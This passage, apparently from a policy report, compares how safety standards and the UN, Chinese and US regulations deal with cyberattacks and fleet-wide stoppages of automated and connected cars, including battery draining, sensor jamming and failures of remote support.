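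The argument also has to change when experience contradicts it. The third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for the safety case after an incident. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has a chapter on activities during operation, which covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. A hundred robotaxis stopping on one evening disproves the claim that they fail independently, whether or not anyone attacked them. The operator can therefore correct the argument and the system without waiting for investigators to determine the cause.

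Field data are much weaker evidence that attacks will not happen. If a fleet drives 100 million hours without a certain random failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / 10⁸ = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

as long as the cars and their use stay the same. The same record with no attacks shows only that nobody has attacked so far, or that nobody noticed. The day after somebody publishes a working method, the old rate means nothing. A safety case can also become an exercise in persuasion, because the company that wants to sell the vehicle writes it. Independent reviewers help, particularly if their task is to find the claim most likely to be false.

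### Ranking attacks without predicting them

Critics of TARA object that nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, because confirmed cases are few, victims may mistake an attack for a breakdown, and attackers change their plans when defences improve. A risk value of 4 is therefore an opinion, although it may look like a measurement.

Defenders of the feasibility rating reply that it measures how easy an attack is to carry out, which is how ISO/SAE defines attack feasibility, rather than how probable an attack is. A company with limited time can use the rating to decide which weakness to fix first without knowing whether anyone will attack.

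This answers the part of the objection about prediction, but a ranking is useful only if it is consistent. Breier and Hou found that two of the standard's three example methods give a very low rating to every attack that needs physical access, however weak the component. Under the points method, the rating for one attack on a control unit's hardware ranged across all four levels, depending on who the attacker was and how much information was already public. They also cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported from within the industry that the points often fail to reflect reality.

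The risk rating in the Level 2 car example also depends on the method used. Under the points-based method, an attack that cuts the car's drive power has low feasibility and a safety risk of 3. The simplest of the three methods gives any attack over a network a high feasibility rating, which raises the risk to 5.

*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* avoids the problem by not rating feasibility. It identifies 37 threats and treats them all as needing action, based on impact alone. This is cautious, but it gives no order of priority to a company that cannot fix everything at once.

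ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), a draft companion to ISO/SAE 21434, takes another approach by using "targeted attack feasibility". GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) defines this as the feasibility rating expected once the protective measures are in place. For example, designers could aim for a very low feasibility rating for any attack that stops a moving car. The draft also sets assurance levels, which determine how rigorous the security work has to be, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025). A target is easier to check than a forecast, though it still depends on the same points.

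Those points go out of date quickly because they measure the skill and time an attack requires. Breier and Hou note that the first person to attack a component may need months, while the next needs only the published instructions and the same equipment. AI agents are reducing both the skill and the time required. McManus reports that 83% of automotive software developers surveyed in 2026 thought cars were likely to become significant targets for hackers within three years. Tamás Pentz of the security company PCA told McManus that criminals have left most known weaknesses alone because they lack the technical means or see too little profit, and AI can supply the means.

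If AI cut the work on the Level 2 car from six months to one, the total would fall from 24 points to 11 and feasibility would rise from low to high, even if the attacker still had to be an expert. Someone would still have to carry the lidar jammer to the roadside, but if AI let a merely proficient attacker prepare it in a week, that total would fall from 18 to 12, which is also high. All three attacks would then have the same feasibility and could be ranked only by impact. Cars often stay on the road for 15 years or more, so a carmaker has to repeat these ratings long after the design is finished.

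## What the regulations require

The ISO and UL standards are voluntary, but carmakers also have to meet binding rules on cybersecurity and automated driving. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must examine and approve a new design before the maker may sell the car, a process called type approval. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and the regulator usually acts afterwards, by seeking a recall.

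Many of the rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two treaties under which the forum works. Under the 1958 agreement, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan, South Korea and EU members, and they accept one another's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada, a global technical regulation is a template that each country may put into its own law.

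| Rule | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155, 156 and 157 | Cybersecurity, software updates, automated lane keeping | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Approved by the forum, in force from late January 2027 at the earliest |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted, but binding only through national law |
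| GB 44495-2024 (China) | Vehicle cybersecurity | In force for new types |
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Published, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
| Connected-vehicle rule (US) | Chinese and Russian technology | In force, in stages by model year |
| New federal guidance (US) | Automated driving systems | In preparation, voluntary |

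### Cybersecurity approval under Regulation 155

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an authority to assess both the company and the car. The company must have a cyber security management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities by which it finds, rates and reduces the risk of attack. The system must cover a vehicle type from its development until the last car of that type is off the road. The system's certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

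The maker must identify the car's critical elements, assess the risks to them and take proportionate measures against those risks. The assessment has to include suppliers and any external systems the car interacts with, so it covers the back-end servers that ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the maker has not considered every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5.

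The maker must also detect attacks on its cars and supply data for forensic analysis. This could help to distinguish sabotage from ordinary breakdowns, but only if someone examines the data. The regulation puts no duty on a garage that replaces a flat battery.

### What the threat list covers

Annex 5 pairs each threat with a countermeasure. These entries bear most directly on availability:

| Entry | Threat | Countermeasure |
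|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | An attack stops the back end from serving cars | Security controls, and recovery measures if the servers are critical |
| 8.1 | Junk data overload the car's information system | Detection and recovery |
| 13.1 | An attack on servers or the network blocks updates | As for 2.1 |
| 16.1 | Someone manipulates a remote function, such as the key or immobiliser | Security controls on systems with remote access |
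| 24.1 | Denial of service disrupts the car's own systems | Detection and recovery |
| 25.2 | Someone falsifies charging values, such as the voltage | Access control |

Entry 2.1 describes an "attack on back-end server" that "stops it functioning", for example by cutting off services that cars rely on. The countermeasure is to restore the servers. UNECE sets no time limit for this and does not require the car to work without them. In the earlier example of cars that need regular permission to start, restoring the servers within three days would count as recovery, although a tenth of the cars would by then be unable to start.

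Entry 8.1 covers "sending a large number of garbage data" to the car. The maker must employ "measures to detect and recover from a denial of service attack". This is realistic because nobody can prevent a stranger from transmitting, but the entry does not specify what the car should do between detection and recovery. At 110 km/h, a car that takes five seconds to recover travels more than 150 metres.

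The same countermeasure applies to entry 24.1, which gives two examples of disruption inside the car: "flooding a CAN bus" and causing faults in a control unit by sending messages at a high rate. Cho and Shin's bus-off attack needs few messages, and the later version by Palanca and colleagues needs none. Both still fall under the entry's general heading, disruption of systems or operations, but a maker that tested only the two examples would miss these attacks, which are harder to notice. The entry also requires more than research can yet supply on existing hardware, since Serag and colleagues found no effective defence against flooding or the bus-off attack.

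The list does not cover sensor jamming well. Entry 16.3 mentions interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", but the listed countermeasure is again security controls on systems with remote access. Those controls suit a radio key better than a lidar, which has to accept light from outside. If a listed countermeasure is not sufficient, the maker must find another, so the authority could still ask what the car does when its sensors are jammed.

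### Is a drained battery covered?

Annex 5 covers the draining of a parked car's battery only by implication, and how well it does so depends on the attacker's method. Someone who runs the heating through a hijacked app account is manipulating a remote function, as in entry 16.1. A false charger that reports a matching voltage, like the one Chen and colleagues built, comes close to entry 25.2. However, the remedy listed there, access control, would not make the car measure the voltage itself.

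The wake-up attack is harder to classify because it could count as denial of service under entry 24.1 or as malicious internal messages under entry 11.1. Entry 11.1 has weaker wording, since measures to detect such messages "should be considered", whereas most of the other countermeasures "shall" be in place. Neither entry requires a detector that stays awake while the car is parked, and one that sleeps with the rest of the car would not protect it.

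Annex 5 is only a minimum, and the maker must also consider "any other relevant risk". The possible effects listed in the annex include "vehicle functions stop working", and UNECE defines risk as harm to an organisation or an individual, without limiting it to injury. A maker that knows about the Michigan experiments therefore has to include battery draining in its assessment. It may still decide that the harm is small and that a minor countermeasure is proportionate, because the regulation sets no minimum time that a parked car must survive an attack.

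Type approval mostly does not cover devices fitted after the sale. The starter blockers in Texas were not part of any vehicle type, so a rule of this kind would have applied to the cars but not to the website used to disable them.

Manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year on the results of their monitoring, including information on new attacks, and confirm that their countermeasures still work. They must report "more frequently if relevant", but UNECE sets no deadline for reporting a serious attack. The regulation also doesn't require them to tell owners.

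### Failed updates and the lane-keeping rule

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. Like Regulation 155, it combines an assessment of the company with requirements for the car. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest standard. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must either return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The car may begin an update only if it has enough power to finish it and to carry out any recovery.

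A car that will not start can be in a safe state, so the regulation protects people more from an update that cuts the motor on a motorway than from one that leaves a parked car unable to start. Its power requirement does help owners in the second case.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, and it must normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². The earlier example of a car stopping from 110 km/h used these values. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The regulation also requires that cyberattacks do not impair the system, but the manufacturer shows this by complying with Regulation No. 155, so Regulation No. 157 adds no separate test of how the car behaves under attack.

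### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of Regulation 185's treaty on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

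Both sets of rules apply from Level 3 upwards. The maker must use a safety case and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech reports that the system must also include cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the security company AUTOCRYPT, links these requirements to Regulations 155 and 156, so the gaps in Annex 5 matter for driverless cars too.

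Makers must test how the car handles faults as well as normal driving. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* explains that Regulation 185 distinguishes normal situations, critical ones that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures, such as the loss of a sensor or computer. A jammed lidar would arguably count as a failure, since the car has lost the sensor's data even though nothing is broken. An amendment to the global version, proposed two weeks before the vote, calls for makers to describe how the system responds to failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's working papers, that response could include redundancy, different kinds of back-up or switching off some automated functions.

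The UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" for the stable stop that ISO calls a minimal risk condition. Systems must be able to reach it by themselves, whether or not they have a person to fall back on. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that, in both cases, a car that leaves the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules. But Canada has since proposed listing the lane, along with the shoulder and a parking space, as an example of where the car may stop.

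#### Lost connections and remote help

The new rules are weakest on remote support, where problems held up the robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025 and probably in Wuhan. The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times, according to a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The draft defines only one of them, remote termination, which switches off automated driving until somebody lifts the order.

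In October 2026, Britain proposed distinguishing remote termination from fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a new working group will take up remote assistance and connectivity, starting with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December, and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. For Regulation 185, about a year separated the working party's approval from the earliest date the regulation could take effect. On the same timetable, a rule on missing remote support would apply from early 2030.

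Remote termination should itself be protected against attack. It lets a company withdraw a dangerous system quickly, and Britain lists it among the reasons a car may have to make a fallback stop. An intruder who could send the termination order to a whole fleet could use it to stop the fleet. If the order worked as intended, the cars would stay out of automated service until the company lifted it, even after the intruder had gone.

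#### Which stops a company must report

Manufacturers must monitor their systems in service and report significant safety events. One reportable event is a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an April 2026 SAE paper, SAE pointed out that this excludes cars that reach the condition but stop in an unsafe place, as well as conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop.

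On that reading, a hundred cars that stop as designed in the lanes of a ring road have not failed. The company would have to report the event only if it qualified for another reason, such as a serious collision, so regulators would lack the data they need to judge whether stopping in a lane is safe. The drafters knew about this problem. In July they removed passages about the choice of stopping place from the guidance on the reporting duty, and agreed to study later the cases in which that choice contributes to a collision.

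Another provision concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. The draft guidance on it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cannot create new obligations, but an authority could use the provision to ask a maker how its cars avoid blocking a junction. The authority would still have to decide how much disruption is unreasonable.

The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The manufacturer must document that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users throughout its life. In 2026 the EU extended the rules to more kinds of vehicle and aligned their definitions with the UN's.

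### China's two mandatory standards

China published GB 44721-2026, its mandatory standard for automated driving, on 30 July 2026, the same day the United Nations circulated Regulation 185. The Chinese standard covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the driver of a Level 3 vehicle does not take over, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes during it. Regulation 157 requires this lane-changing ability only for lane keeping above 60 km/h.

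The June draft requires the system to handle communication failures without outside help, which goes further than the UN rules and addresses the likely cause of the Wuhan stoppage. The requirement's value depends on what counts as handling the failure, since a car acts without outside help whether it stops in the middle of a ring road or drives on to the next exit. Only driving on would have spared the people stuck in Wuhan, so the requirement is most useful if the car can also change lanes.

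China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the country's national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's vehicle security standard, GB 44495-2024, similarly requires a management system much like that in Regulation 155 but adds technical requirements and test methods. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. A separate 2021 rule requires companies to report vulnerabilities in network products to the industry ministry within two days.

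### The United States

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. As a member of the 1998 agreement, it is expected to start the process of adopting the new global regulation, in whole or in part. If it decides it cannot, it has to give the forum its reasons in writing, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

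NHTSA is replacing its voluntary guidance of 2017 with new guidance that will also be voluntary. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* sets out a plan to publish drafts chapter by chapter and combine them later. Chapters may cover remote assistance and how cars interact with emergency crews, both of which caused trouble in San Francisco. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

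NHTSA has more power after something goes wrong. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds before impact. The order does not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, and NHTSA can demand a recall. However, the Jeep case showed that the two can disagree about whether a security hole is a defect.

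Some states go further. California's Assembly Bill 1777 has required companies operating driverless cars to maintain an emergency telephone line for first responders since 1 July 2026. The cars also need a two-way voice link to a remote worker. Officials can send the company an emergency message marking off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The law addresses several complaints from the December blackout, but it evidently did not prevent the fireworks jam in San Francisco three days after it took effect. An order to leave is of little use when a car is boxed in, out of charge or cut off from the company, but is more useful early on, to keep other cars away. These orders also need strong authentication, because a forged one could clear robotaxis from a whole district.

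The Commerce Department has addressed another risk, that a foreign government could make a supplier disable cars. Its connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans passenger cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware in model year 2030. The rule removes one set of suppliers whose signed updates a car would accept, but it doesn't stop an intruder in an American company's servers from sending the same commands, or limit what those commands can do.

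### The regimes compared

| | UN rules | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car immobilised | Covered by implication in Regulation 155 | General duties in GB 44495-2024 | No specific rule, recall if it is a safety defect |
| Function lost in motion | Fallback manoeuvre (157), mitigated risk condition (185, not yet in force) | Minimum risk manoeuvre, with lane changes at Level 3 (from July 2027) | No federal rule for automated systems, recall powers |
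| Connection lost | Recovery of critical servers (155), rules on missing remote support still to come | System copes without outside help (June 2026 draft) | No federal rule, guidance on remote assistance planned |
| Whole fleet stopped | Security controls on the back end (155) | Case-by-case action, such as the permit freeze after Wuhan | California's two-minute order, federal ban on some suppliers |
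| Duty to report | Yearly on attacks (155), significant safety events (185) | Vulnerabilities within two days | Crashes and safety defects |

The regulations protect best against a single car losing a function while moving, because safety engineers have always studied that failure. Protection is weakest against a stoppage of many cars. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to protect its servers, but an authority approves one vehicle type at a time and has no figure for how many cars a single command may stop. None of the reporting duties in the table applies just because many cars have stopped.

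### Performance goals or prescribed designs

Most regulators and companies want rules that state what a car must achieve and leave the design to the maker. In comments to NHTSA on the global regulation, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register cars, supported performance requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). The UN working group's mandate also calls for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals.

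There is a strong case for this approach because the field changes so quickly. Japan, for example, wants the forum to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. A rule written for six separate processing stages would fit such a system badly. Attackers also change their methods, and a maker that only had to install a listed defence would have little reason to look for new weaknesses.

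Broad goals are hard to check. Regulation 155 calls for "proportionate" measures within a "reasonable timeframe". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. The experts writing the guidance worked through nearly 60 change requests at one meeting in Brussels. Since countries accept one another's approvals, a manufacturer could also seek out the most lenient authority. To prevent this, Regulation 155 requires authorities to share their methods and criteria before they grant their first approval.

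Industry groups worry that rules based on management systems multiply paperwork. In September 2026, the European suppliers' association CLEPA, the carmakers' body OICA and a trailer makers' group objected to a proposal that the same authority should certify a company's management system and approve its vehicles. They expect this to force makers with approvals in several countries to have one system certified two or three times, which would cost money without making any car harder for an attacker to immobilise.

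Exact numbers are easier to enforce. A test team can find out in an afternoon whether a car waits 10 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². But a number does not have to prescribe a design. A regulator could require, for instance, that a parked car with a healthy battery still starts after 24 hours of hostile wake-up messages. With the 9 ampere-hours that Cho and colleagues assumed an attacker could drain, the car could draw at most

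9 / 24 = 0.375 amps

on average. The compact SUV they measured drew 2.5 amps with its units merely awake, so its maker would have to cut that by 85%, fit a larger battery or have the units stop responding once the charge ran low. The regulator would not need to care which. Similar limits could apply to the time a driverless car may block a traffic lane or the number of cars one command can stop.

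Regulators have little evidence for setting those numerical limits, particularly for mass stoppages. A limit that is too strict could lead carmakers to remove useful functions, and one that is too loose would give official approval to a weak design. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), regards the UN rules as the start of a framework that will need continued refinement. Better reporting of stops that injure nobody would be a sensible first refinement, because regulators could then base the limits on how cars behave on the road.
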